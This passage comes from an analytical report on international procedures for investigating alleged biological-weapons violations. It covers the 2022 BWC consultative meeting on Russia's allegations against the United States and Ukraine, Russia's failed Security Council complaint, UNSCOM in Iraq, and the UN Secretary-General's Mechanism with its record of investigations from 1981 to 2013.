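The brief August session opened two days before the 60-day deadline, but members did not start considering the allegations until ten days later. The rule sets a deadline only for opening the meeting.

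Russia offered four main pieces of evidence. It cited an American patent that it said could be used in biological warfare, and microbe collections in Ukrainian laboratories that it said had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine. It also cited a Turkish-made drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funding for Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine answered in statements and technical presentations. Just before the meeting, they and eight other countries had issued a joint statement on what such threat reduction programmes had done for global health security.

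None of the four items shows that anyone made or used a weapon. Patents describe possible uses, and public health laboratories routinely keep dangerous microbes. How Russia obtained some of its material was also a problem. The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* describes Russia searching laboratories in occupied Ukrainian territory for incriminating documents, and warns that collecting evidence under occupation would have raised serious questions about its forensic value. An independent team might have addressed those questions, but the meeting did not have one to send.

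Eighty-nine members attended the meeting, fewer than half of those entitled to, along with Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Lentzos read their statements and classified their positions.

| Position | Participants |
|---|---|
| Alleged that the United States and Ukraine had broken the treaty | 1 (Russia) |
| Denied the allegation as the accused | 2 |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure or saw questions left to answer, without alleging a breach | 8 |
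| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported the treaty and the consultation procedure without taking sides | 12 |
| Made no public statement | 25 |

Even Russia's closest partners were careful in their support. China went furthest and put its own list of questions to the United States, while Iran supported little more than Russia's right to ask for a meeting. The meeting ended without consensus on whether the allegations had merit. Russia then made an Article VI complaint, and in November the Security Council declined to open the investigation Russia wanted.

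### Why these meetings do not reach a finding

BWC meetings make decisions of substance by consensus, so any participant can block one. A finding that the United States had broken the treaty would have needed American agreement, and a finding that cleared it would have needed Russia's. The Trench calls this a fundamental design flaw because no clear determination is possible when the accuser and the accused are both part of the consensus.

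Worse, the result of a meeting is almost no evidence of whether the allegations were true. If the Russian allegations had been true, the meeting would have ended the same way, because the United States would still have denied them. Anyone who wants to know what happened in a Ukrainian laboratory or a Cuban potato field has to read the papers that each side submitted.

In The Trench's view, excluding the two adversaries would not work. It proposes that members decide by a qualified majority (a set share of votes larger than half) and accept the outcome. The statements of 2022 give a rough idea of how such a vote might have gone. Of the 89 members present, 44 rejected the allegations, including the two accused. That is less than half, so a rule requiring two-thirds of those present would have produced no finding. If only the members who took a side had counted, the result would have been 44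 against 8, well over two-thirds. The eight were Russia and seven members that sided with it but had not themselves alleged a breach. The outcome would have depended on how abstentions were treated, as in the vote on Northland's request.

The Trench concedes that such a vote would give a collective political judgement, not a statement of fact, and notes that Russia, Iran and China have rejected even the scientific findings of chemical weapons inspectors in Syria. A majority vote would be more useful for deciding whether to send investigators than for deciding who is guilty. For that, the BWC would need a new voting rule, a team to send and a duty on the host state to receive it.

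### What a meeting can still achieve

A meeting forces an accuser to be specific. Russia had to set out its claims in writing, and the United States and Ukraine answered them in writing. Members agreed to meet in private and keep no summary records, but each could ask for its papers to be published, and more than 70 are now available. Lentzos notes that only a procedural report and a follow-up letter are officially available from the 1997 meeting. The 2022 papers also show that no other government was willing to endorse the charge of a treaty violation, which was harder to see while Russia was making the accusation in press conferences.

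Because any request is accepted, a state can also use a meeting to make an accusation it cannot support. Ireland urged Russia to stop misusing the consultation procedures, and Sweden called on it to end its disinformation campaign. A standard of evidence might have kept out the Russian request, but it might also have kept out an American request over Sverdlovsk in 1980, when the United States had a well-founded suspicion but little proof. A low standard seems defensible here because a meeting takes up a few days of the accused state's time and gives no access to its territory. It would be harder to defend if a request could lead to inspectors entering a laboratory.

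Consultation should work best when both governments want to clear up a misunderstanding, but such governments can usually do that between themselves. The meeting could also refer an allegation of use to the UN Secretary-General, and the BWC Secretariat's 2004 paper notes that action under Article V could lead to an investigation by him. But any UN member can already ask him for one on its own, so a referral by consensus would add little beyond political weight.

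### The Working Group and the search for something stronger

Several of the states that took no side in September 2022 said they would prefer a way to verify compliance. That December, the BWC's Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group, open to all members, to recommend measures for strengthening the treaty. Compliance and verification was one of its seven topics. Members had not negotiated on verification since talks on a protocol to the treaty collapsed in 2001. The conference gave the group 60 days of meetings over four years and told it to work by consensus.

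The chair's text in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends that members set up another open-ended group, this time only on compliance and verification, but would not itself create any investigative power. The new group would consider on-site inspections, remote checks, mandatory declarations, and a possible permanent organisation. It would also consider investigative measures "able to rapidly and credibly look into allegations" of non-compliance, balanced against protecting national security information and commercial secrets. The draft does not address who could start an investigation, on what evidence, or whether the host state could refuse.

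By February 2026 there was a clear consensus in favour of the new group, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily report by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. But members disagreed about what the group should discuss. The United States wanted to confine verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they hold. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, on peaceful scientific cooperation, which would let them raise refusals to export equipment as a compliance problem. Others pointed out that further articles also contain prohibitions.

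Members also disagreed on whether verification must be legally binding. Some delegations argued that a voluntary system could not be effective, while others saw merit in a binding core supplemented by voluntary measures. Lentzos records that China and Russia had jointly called in February 2022 for new negotiations on a legally binding protocol. The United States questioned the wording on "legally-binding" measures when the Working Group met again in August 2026. At the same session, India asked that any arrangement apply to all members equally and without discrimination, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). CBW Events also reported that the United States has promoted a presidential proposal on AI and BWC verification, but that many aspects of it were still unresolved when American officials presented it at a side event in December 2025.

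Most delegations broadly support the draft. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two that have objected in recent sessions. The Working Group decides by consensus, so either could block the report, as could any other member that wants to avoid a future investigation.

The ninth session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, made progress on the wording but adopted only a procedural report. On the last day, a Dutch diplomat offered a compromise on the scope of the verification talks, based on the language of Article I. The new group would discuss prohibited activities, then agents and toxins (including their quantities), and then equipment and means of delivery. The chair asked whether everyone could accept this, and a United Nations transcript shows no objection. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that almost all the sub-paragraphs on what the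 verification talks might cover now have provisional agreement. So does 93.5 percent of the whole draft, counting text agreed only in informal talks. Members may withdraw that agreement if the report as a whole fails.

After August, the group had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates he remained optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether to move the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. That would suit investigations of alleged attacks, but the protocol does not ban making or holding the weapons, so it would not cover an allegation like Russia's.

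If the draft succeeds, the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 could set up the verification group. Under the chair's October 2025 text, the group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner.

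## The Security Council: the only route that can override refusal

BWC members have not yet agreed on a verification system, so a member that suspects a secret weapons programme and wants investigators rather than a meeting has to go to the UN Security Council. Five of the Council's fifteen members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent and can veto its decisions. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Of the four existing routes, only the Council can order a state to admit investigators. It has done so over biological weapons only in Iraq, after the 1991 Gulf War. It can also decline to act, as it did in November 2022 with the only complaint so far under Article VI of the BWC.

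### Article 34 and Chapter VII

The UN Charter gives the Council two main legal bases for an inquiry. One is Article 34, in Chapter VI on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which allows the Council to "investigate any dispute", or any situation that might cause friction between states, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. The Council doesn't have to show beforehand that a threat exists. Article 34 could therefore cover an outbreak of unknown origin, because a dispute between two states over the outbreak is enough.

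Article 34 is much weaker on access. Lawyers disagree about whether it obliges the host state to admit an investigation team, and in practice such missions have relied on the host's consent. The Trench points out that a UN team could not have entered Ukraine in 2022 without Kyiv's authorisation, even to reach areas that Russian forces held. Similarly, in March 1988 UN investigators could not travel to Halabja, an Iraqi town that Iraq had attacked with chemical weapons, although Iran controlled much of the surrounding region.

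Chapter VII lets the Council impose binding measures. Under Article 39, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42, and Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out its decisions. Article 2(7) generally bars the UN from intervening in states' domestic affairs, but it makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. If a Chapter VII resolution orders Southland to open a laboratory, Southland's consent is not legally required.

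The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the term to disease. In September 2014 it determined in resolution 2177 that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was such a threat, although Ebola was spreading naturally. The resolution mainly called for aid and open borders. It did not invoke Chapter VII or start an inquiry, but it suggests that the Council can treat an outbreak as a security matter without knowing its cause.

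| | Article 34 | Chapter VII |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council must find first | A dispute, or a situation that may cause friction | A threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression |
| Votes needed to start an inquiry | Nine, with no veto | Nine, with no veto |
| Must a party to the dispute abstain? | Yes, on paper | No |
| Can the host state refuse entry? | In practice, yes | Not lawfully, if the resolution orders access |
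| What the Council can do about a refusal | Pass a new resolution under Chapter VII | Impose sanctions or authorise force |

### An Article VI complaint, step by step

Any of the BWC's 189 members may complain to the Council, whether or not it has a seat there, but only if it "finds" that another member is in breach of the treaty. This is a more serious step than requesting a formal consultative meeting. Northland could not complain merely of an odd outbreak of plague in Southland, because it would have to allege a violation.

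The complaint should include a request for the Council to consider it, along with "all possible evidence." Read literally, that means everything the complaining state has, but the phrase sets no minimum. BWC members have never agreed on what kind of evidence they expect.

The Council then decides whether to put the matter on its agenda. That decision is procedural, so nine votes suffice and no permanent member can veto it. The Council can therefore debate an accusation against a permanent member even if that member objects. It has no duty to take further action. Under Article VI it "may" initiate an investigation, and the treaty sets no deadline for deciding and no consequence for failing to decide.

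The Security Council needs nine votes in favour to start an investigation, and any permanent member can block it by voting against. A permanent member's abstention does not block the investigation, but it does not count towards the nine votes. A proposal made during the BWC negotiations would have had the permanent members give up their veto over investigations of alleged breaches, but it failed.

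Every BWC member has undertaken to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. This is the main thing Article VI adds, because any UN member can already bring a dispute to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter. The undertaking amounts to host consent given in advance, but only in general terms. The treaty contains no rules on which sites a host must open, how quickly, or what it may withhold as a military or commercial secret. A government could claim to be cooperating while it argued over each of these.

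### Russia's complaint of October 2022

Russia submitted its complaint against the United States and Ukraine on 24 October 2022, about six weeks after the September consultations in Geneva ended without agreement. The version first circulated to Council members was 309 pages long, according to The Trench, and included the material Russia had already shown at press conferences and earlier Council sessions. Russia attached a draft resolution. A BWC member without a Council seat could have submitted the complaint, but not a resolution for the Council to vote on.

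The draft would have created a commission of all 15 Council members, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022). The commission was to investigate the complaint and present recommendations by 30 November, in time for the BWC's Ninth Review Conference. Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the two accused states, would both have sat on the commission. Ukraine, the other accused state, would not have, because it was not on the Council.

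*Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* (Quinn, 2022) noted that the draft gave no indication of how the commission would operate. The draft named no chair and set no rules for gathering evidence. Only Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, hinted at a field visit, when he spoke of "dispatching" the commission during the Council's debate on the complaint on 27 October.

Nebenzia returned to the American funding and the microbe collections that Russia had raised in Geneva. He said that 30 laboratories had received funding by 2020 and that an institute in Odesa held more cholera and anthrax samples than a country without mass outbreaks could need for peaceful purposes. He also described research on migratory birds and bats as a study of ways to deliver a weapon. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, answered that public health laboratories routinely study migratory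 animals to track the diseases they carry.

The Odesa samples were legally relevant, because the BWC bans agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. But their presence alone could not show what they were for. An expert visit might have helped, but a commission of diplomats with about four weeks and no agreed access would probably have just reviewed the same documents again.

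Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, repeated at the same meeting that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. According to the United Nations, he also said that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Several members relied on his statement that the UN knew of no programme when they rejected the complaint. That statement is weaker evidence than they suggested, because an office that cannot inspect laboratories is unlikely to learn of a secret programme. Russia made much the same point and argued that the office was depending on Ukraine's own declarations.

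Russia held two rounds of negotiations on the text. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), some members asked for a precise mandate, structure and working methods because any commission would set a precedent for later complaints. Russia put the draft to a vote without changing it.

### Why the draft failed

| Vote on 2 November 2022 | Council members |
|---|---|
| For (2) | China, Russia |
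| Against (3) | Britain, France, United States |
| Abstained (10) | Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

The draft was seven votes short of the nine it needed. The three votes against it came from permanent members, but they did not count as vetoes because, as Security Council Report explained that day, a vote against is a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. If seven of the ten abstaining members had voted with Russia, any one of the three could have blocked the commission.

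The Trench instead interprets the vote as procedural, which would mean that no veto applied. Its evidence is that the Council's president announced that the draft had failed to obtain "the required number of votes" and did not mention a negative vote by a permanent member. If that were right, nine members could start an investigation against the wishes of all five permanent members.

The wording is weak support for such a large conclusion, because the president could have used it for any draft with only two votes in favour. Under the prevailing legal view, a permanent member can veto a decision to investigate. That view dates from 1945, when the Charter's main sponsors argued in a statement that an investigation could begin a "chain of events" leading to enforcement. The one notable precedent to the contrary is from 1959, when the Council sent a subcommittee to inquire into fighting in Laos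 despite a Soviet vote against it, after the Council's president had ruled the matter procedural. The Soviet Union called the decision invalid. A future majority could try this again, but it would be relying on a precedent more than sixty years old.

### How much evidence the members wanted

The members that abstained did so for different reasons. The UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), the official record of the meeting, contains explanations from nine of the ten. Six of them found Russia's case inadequate.

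Mexico gave the fullest explanation. It accepted that the Council could take up an Article VI complaint and did not see the lack of a precedent as a reason to refuse. But it argued that a complaining state must provide credible evidence and that Russia had not done so. It also thought it unrealistic to set up a commission, investigate and report within 28 days. It said that no state could be "judge and jury" of an independent commission and that Russia, as a party to the war, should not sit on one.

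Ireland found no substantive or credible evidence, and Albania called the claims unsubstantiated. Brazil said the conditions for an investigation were not met "at the moment". Norway concluded that the documents annexed to the complaint were mostly Russia's own assertions and interpretations. It thought they even suggested that the American-Ukrainian cooperation was peaceful.

These members applied different standards of proof. Mexico asked for credible evidence, Norway for "probable cause" and Ghana for a "compelling prima facie case" (one strong enough to need an answer). Article VI contains none of these phrases. Some threshold is reasonable when a complaint could lead to an inspection, but a state preparing a complaint today still could not tell which standard it had to meet.

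The other three explanations were less about the evidence. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on the "triggers and modalities" of Article VI before the Council used it. India preferred consultation and a legally binding verification protocol. Kenya stressed that all sides would need confidence in whoever investigated. Gabon did not explain its vote, although it had called for an impartial inquiry the week before.

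Russia blamed the Western members for the outcome. In *Explanation of vote by First Deputy Permanent Representative Dmitry Polyanskiy*, Polyanskiy accused them of sabotaging the negotiations because they feared what a commission might examine. He also complained that they had substituted their national assessments for a Council decision. This last complaint has some merit, since two of the governments assessing the evidence, the American and the Russian, were parties to the dispute. But the Council consists of governments, and most of those that found the evidence insufficient were not parties to the dispute.

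China argued that Russia had not received full answers to its questions and that nobody should block the investigation. China did not endorse the allegations themselves, according to the UN Security Council's record. The Trench suggests a further motive: if later inquiries had copied the model of a commission made up of all Council members, China would have had a permanent seat on each, including any into its own conduct.

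The result could have been closer under a different rule, even if members had held the same opinions. In a red-light vote with no veto, the inquiry would have gone ahead unless nine members voted to stop it. The three members that voted against Russia's commission and the six that found the case inadequate add up to exactly nine. If one of those six had still abstained, the commission would have gone ahead.

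Five days after the vote, Russia's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (2022) proposed that government experts from BWC members draft the missing rules for starting and conducting Article VI investigations by 2026. The group would have worked by consensus, so any state that feared an investigation could have blocked the rules. The paper also asserted that only the Council may initiate an investigation of an alleged breach, including the use of a biological weapon. That reading would have made every such investigation subject to the veto. The Ninth Review Conference created the broader Working Group instead.

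To curb repeated accusations, The Trench proposed barring a state from supporting a complaint with evidence that another formal consultative body had already found inconclusive or insufficient. This would have stopped Russia in 2022, but it would also stop stronger complaints. An accused state could withhold consensus to keep a consultative meeting inconclusive, then argue that the evidence was no longer admissible before the Council. Requiring some new evidence, such as a laboratory result or a witness, would be easier to defend.

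### Must the accused abstain?

On paper, the Charter limits the veto in cases like this. Under Article 27(3), a party to a dispute "shall abstain from voting" when the Council takes decisions under Chapter VI. In 1945, Britain and the United States thought no member should judge its own case, even when the Council was considering enforcement, while the Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto intact. They compromised on a duty to abstain that does not apply to enforcement decisions under Chapter VII.

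The argument for applying the rule to Article VI complaints starts with the basis for the investigation. A decision to investigate normally rests on Article 34, which is in Chapter VI. When one state accuses another of breaking a treaty and the other denies it, the two are in a dispute. Both are parties to it, so both should abstain, including any permanent member.

Russia and the United States both voted on the draft in November 2022. If they had abstained, the count would have been one in favour, two against and twelve abstentions, and the draft would still have failed. The abstention rule would change the outcome only if a complaint against a permanent member had nine votes in favour and no other permanent member was willing to veto it.

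Members did observe the duty in the Council's early years. Britain abstained in 1947 on its dispute with Albania over the Corfu Channel, where mines had damaged British warships. Argentina abstained in 1960 when the Council considered Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. Since then members have almost entirely ignored the rule. When Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, only Norway said that Russia should have abstained, and only after the vote.

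Governments still invoke the rule often enough that it probably remains valid law, but it is hard to apply to a state that doesn't want to comply. That state can argue that the matter is a "situation" and not a "dispute", that it is not a party, or that the Council is acting under Chapter VII. The International Court of Justice held in a 1971 advisory opinion that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and who the parties are. By long practice, a permanent member can veto that determination too. The other Council members would then have to declare its vote void, and each of the other four permanent members would know that the Council could later do the same to it.

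If the rule were revived, an accused permanent member could not veto an investigation under Article 34, but the host country could in practice still refuse investigators entry. Overriding that refusal would take a Chapter VII resolution, which the accused member could veto as usual.

### Iraq after 1991

The Council's main use of compulsion over biological weapons was against Iraq, after a war. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out in February 1991. On 3 April the Council adopted resolution 687 under Chapter VII by twelve votes to one, with two abstentions. The resolution made a formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq accepting its terms. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons within 15 days and let the UN supervise their destruction. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), could inspect any site it chose, whether or not Iraq had declared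 it.

Iraq accepted three days later, so the host had formally consented, but it had just lost a war and could not sell its oil. The oil embargo would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, so any permanent member could use its veto, which usually protects states from pressure, to keep the embargo in force.

Even with these powers, UNSCOM needed more than four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons agents for offensive use. In its first declaration, Iraq denied having any biological weapons. In August 1991 it admitted only to military research. Inspectors visited Al Hakam, its main production plant, that year but could not prove what it was for, and Iraq presented it as a civilian factory.

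Most of the decisive evidence came from outside Iraq. UNSCOM traced Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, and found that it had bought nearly 40 tonnes, far more than its hospitals could use. Confronted with the discrepancy, Iraq conceded on 1 July 1995 that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, but it still denied putting them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996.

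The inspectors had the right to enter sites, but they also needed time, suppliers' records and a defector. Investigators can trace a weapons programme's purchases, buildings and staff for years, but an inquiry into an outbreak could not wait through four years of obstruction.

Iraq also had to be kept under pressure to comply. It repeatedly obstructed inspections, and UNSCOM's staff left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country. A year later, resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. They left in March 2003, just before the invasion, and American-led search teams later found no stocks of biological weapons. Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s, but without supervision,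 and could not prove it.

In the November 2022 debate, Mexico cited UNMOVIC as proof that the Council knows how to investigate weapons programmes, with a detailed mandate based on established facts. The comparison is fair, since Russia's draft had neither a detailed mandate nor established facts. But the Council wrote UNMOVIC's mandate after a war and nearly a decade of inspections and sanctions, and a state complaining about a suspicious outbreak would have no such history to draw on.

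A similar operation would also need the permanent members to stay united. In 1991 none of them was prepared to protect Iraq, and only Cuba voted against resolution 687. When the Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999, China, France and Russia abstained.

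## The Secretary-General's authority to investigate alleged use

The UN Secretary-General can start an investigation without a vote, whereas the Security Council needs nine votes and no veto. Any UN member can report to him a possible use of a chemical, biological or toxin weapon, and he alone decides whether the report justifies an investigation. This standing authority, called the Secretary-General's Mechanism, has led to several investigations of chemical weapons but none of a biological weapon. It does not give investigators the right to enter a country.

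### How the General Assembly created the authority

The mechanism grew out of the American "yellow rain" allegations. The United States alleged that Lao and Vietnamese forces had attacked the Hmong, an ethnic group in Laos, and that Vietnam had carried out similar attacks in Cambodia and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. In 1980 the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote and none has a veto, asked the Secretary-General to establish the facts. The resolution, 35/144 C, passed by 78 votes to 17, with 36 abstentions, according to Jakob and colleagues.

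Two years later, the Assembly made the request general. In resolution 37/98 D, it asked the Secretary-General to look into information from any member state about possible violations of the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using such weapons, or of related customary law. The resolution passed by 86 votes to 19, with 33 abstentions. Western countries voted for both resolutions, while the Soviet Union and its allies voted against them. Each time, about four in ten participating states voted against or abstained.

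The authority might have remained a Western project without the Iran-Iraq War. Iran first told the Secretary-General on 3 November 1983 that Iraq was using chemical weapons. It sent 15 more letters before the first UN mission arrived, according to a letter to the Secretary-General from the Iranian diplomat Fadaifard (2002). Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, then Secretary-General, appointed that mission in March 1984 after consulting Iraq, according to the United Nations' *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général pour enquêter* (1986).

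Both superpowers initially opposed Pérez de Cuéllar's inquiries. The Soviet Union apparently believed that only the Security Council should decide on investigations, and the United States hoped Iraq would win the war and was willing to overlook its actions. Pérez de Cuéllar went ahead, and his experts confirmed repeated chemical attacks. Jakob and colleagues suggest that the scale of the attacks, and public pressure, then led the superpowers to reconsider. On 30 November 1987 the Assembly adopted resolution 42/37 C without a vote, asking the Secretary-General to investigate when any member reported a possible use of these weapons and to send the results promptly to all members.

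The Security Council added its support in resolution 620 of 26 August 1988, which encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use promptly. The Council also decided to consider "appropriate and effective measures" immediately, taking his findings into account, if anyone used chemical weapons again. According to the summary in UNODA's *Key Documents for the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*, this commitment covered only chemical weapons, so the Council did not promise to follow up an investigation of a biological attack.

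### The debate over an obligatory inquiry

The Assembly left the detailed procedure to a group of six experts, from Bulgaria, Egypt, France, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States. They met in Geneva in 1988 and 1989 and approved their guidelines unanimously. The United Nations published them in October 1989 as document A/44/561.

According to paragraph 9, the experts and the governments they consulted argued mainly about how to get information in time, so they considered making on-site investigations obligatory under stated conditions, which would have triggered them automatically. But in paragraph 10 they wrote only that a warranted investigation "should" take place and that states "should" permit it, and they made all their guidelines "recommendations only".

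The experts explained this choice by their role and mandate. They advised in a personal capacity and could not bind the Secretary-General or any government. The Assembly could not have bound a host state either, because its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Obliging states to admit investigators would have required a treaty. Diplomats were negotiating one for chemical weapons at the time, and the experts repeatedly discussed its draft text.

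In his covering note to the guidelines, Pérez de Cuéllar stressed that the recommendations were the experts' own, and said he could not judge every aspect of such complex and technical work. The General Assembly endorsed the guidelines by consensus on 4 December 1990, in resolution 45/57 C. The endorsement gave them political weight, but they remained recommendations.

### From a report to a decision

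Under paragraph 25, any UN member with information about a possible use may report it. The member doesn't have to be the victim, a neighbour or a party to the conflict. Under paragraph 26, the report should include supporting information, and Appendix I lists the details to send if they are available.

The original appendix had fourteen headings, including the location, the weather, the casualties, their symptoms and any samples. The options for the type of weapon were aerial bombardment, rockets, artillery and "others". A government could fill this in after a chemical attack on a battlefield, but would have left much of it blank if a disease had spread for two weeks before anybody became suspicious. Experts convened by UNODA revised the appendices in 2007 to better cover biological events, and the current version includes questions about unusual outbreaks.

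The Secretary-General then assesses the report. Paragraph 28 suggests that he consider whether the information is sufficient, conclusive and credible, but it sets no minimum standard. He can decide alone or seek advice on legal, scientific, military and logistical questions from expert consultants, whom member states propose and he appoints. If the report is unclear, he should ask the reporting state for clarification, which it should provide within 24 to 36 hours. He can also use information from other governments.

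Under paragraph 32, the Secretary-General should decide whether to investigate within 24 hours of receiving the report and send a team within 48 hours of deciding, in both cases "if possible". Negotiations over access should begin as soon as he decides and continue while the team prepares.

These time limits can conflict, because a clarification can take longer than the 24 hours allowed for the whole decision. The BWC Secretariat counts the 24 hours from the "final submission" of the report, which removes the contradiction but means that a request for more detail delays the deadline.

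Suppose Northland reports at noon on Monday that Southland's aircraft have sprayed plague bacteria over a Northland town. The Secretary-General immediately asks for clarification, and Northland takes the full 36 hours to reply. On the BWC Secretariat's reading, he should decide whether to investigate by the end of Wednesday, and the team should leave by the end of Friday. The guidelines provide no consequence if he misses either deadline. Northland's request remains open, but no inquiry starts automatically.

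If the Secretary-General finds an investigation warranted, the experts expected him to forgo one "only in extraordinary circumstances". They had debated making an investigation obligatory but settled on this presumption. Paragraph 33 sets out the grounds for not sending a team to the site.

| Ground for not sending a team | Who should receive the reasons | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| The report is still too uncertain after clarification | The reporting state | No specific alternative |
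| Technical factors, such as the passage of time, would prevent an objective inquiry | All UN members | A written evaluation of the report |
| The Secretary-General cannot ensure safe access | All UN members | An inquiry from a neighbouring country or, failing that, a written evaluation |

In each case, he should keep following events and send a team later if a useful opportunity arises.

A Secretary-General who wants to avoid a confrontation can most easily decline to investigate on the ground of uncertainty. He should consult experts, but the judgement is largely his own, and he has to explain it only to the state that made the report. That state can publish his explanation if it thinks he has given in to pressure. Keeping the reasons private lets the UN turn down a weak accusation without circulating it to every government.

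The Security Council has no formal part in the decision to investigate, so no permanent member can veto it. But the permanent members still have influence over the Secretary-General, since each can veto his reappointment. Jakob and colleagues think he would probably consult Council members before launching an investigation, as his predecessors sometimes did.

### Why the host state can still refuse

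Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, all UN members "should grant rapid access" to the Secretary-General's team if he asks, and should be called upon not to refuse. The guidelines provide no way to compel a state that refuses. In 1996, BWC members pledged to cooperate fully with such investigations. The pledge adds political pressure, but it also lacks a procedure for entry.

Once a host agrees, the UN and the host settle security and transport arrangements and record them in an exchange of letters. The guidelines recommend that the team be able to interview anyone it considers necessary, bring in its own equipment without a customs inspection, use that equipment freely and take samples out of the country. In return, the host may send an observer with the team, provided the observer doesn't delay the work, and may receive duplicates of the samples.

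In the example above, Northland is both the reporting state and the host, so it would probably welcome the team. If the spraying had been part of a civil war in Southland, the government there could keep investigators out. The Secretary-General could then send a team to a neighbouring country if evidence might be available there.

That alternative may be more useful for a disease than for a chemical attack, because infected people can carry the agent across a border. A hospital in Northland could supply blood samples and the agent's genome. But the team would still lack Southland's local health records and access to the early patients who never left, and it might need those to tell an attack from a natural outbreak.

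### The investigations from 1981 to 2013

| Years | Place | Who asked | Host's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | Laos, Cambodia, Vietnam | United States | Refused cooperation | Inconclusive |
| 1981–82 | Afghanistan | United States | Refused cooperation | Inconclusive |
| 1984–88 | Iran and Iraq | Iran, and Iraq in 1988 | Iran and Iraq received missions | Chemical weapons use confirmed |
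| 1992 | Mozambique | Mozambique | Had requested the inquiry | Inconclusive |
| 1992 | Azerbaijan | Armenia | Received the team | No evidence of chemical weapons |
| 2013 | Syria | Syria, Britain, France, United States | Admitted the team after five months | Use confirmed in four of seven incidents |

The first two inquiries, often called the "yellow rain" investigations, took place before the permanent mechanism existed. The accused governments refused the experts access to every site. The experts found signs that someone might have used a toxic chemical in some instances, but they could not establish it. The yellow rain itself probably had a natural cause, so access might have cleared the governments of at least part of the charge, but their refusal left the suspicion in place for years.

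Iran wanted the UN to see its casualties. Iraq eventually requested an investigation too, alleging on 3 July 1988 that Iranian forces had used chemical weapons against its troops, according to the United Nations' *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général pour enquêter* (1988). Each side then had a reason to admit investigators to territory where it claimed to have been attacked.

The two inquiries of 1992 were the first under the new guidelines, according to UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations of the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*. In one, Mozambique's government accused the rebel movement RENAMO of a chemical attack, which the UN experts could not confirm. In the other, Azerbaijan accused Armenia of using chemical weapons, and Armenia requested an inquiry to refute the claim. The team found no evidence that Armenia had used them. As the accuser,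 Azerbaijan would have found it awkward to keep the investigators out.

Syria's government was the host, one of the states requesting an inquiry, and a suspect. In March 2013 it asked the UN to investigate an attack near Aleppo that it blamed on rebels. Western governments reported other incidents and suspected the Syrian government. The UN wanted to investigate those too, and it argued with Syria for months over which sites the team could visit. The team reached Damascus on 18 August, five months after the Secretary-General set up the mission, although the guidelines recommend 48 hours.

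Jakob and colleagues cite Syria as evidence that practical problems often make the timetable hard to meet. The dispute over sites suggests that politics mattered at least as much in this case. Three days after the team arrived, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus. Because the investigators were already in the country, they could collect fresh samples within days, which they had been unable to do for the earlier attacks. They confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not include identifying who had fired the rockets.

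The two outright refusals came from accused governments that had no allegation of their own to prove. Two cases are few, but they fit the guidelines, which offer such a government nothing in return for opening its territory. But cooperation did not guarantee a finding. Mozambique requested an investigation itself, and the report was inconclusive.

After the Ghouta attack, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that treaty's inspectors took over. They now handle nearly all chemical allegations, because 193 states belong to the treaty. UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes the mechanism as the only international means of investigating an alleged use of biological weapons. That is now its main purpose, though it has never been used for it.

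### Why nobody has used it for a biological weapon

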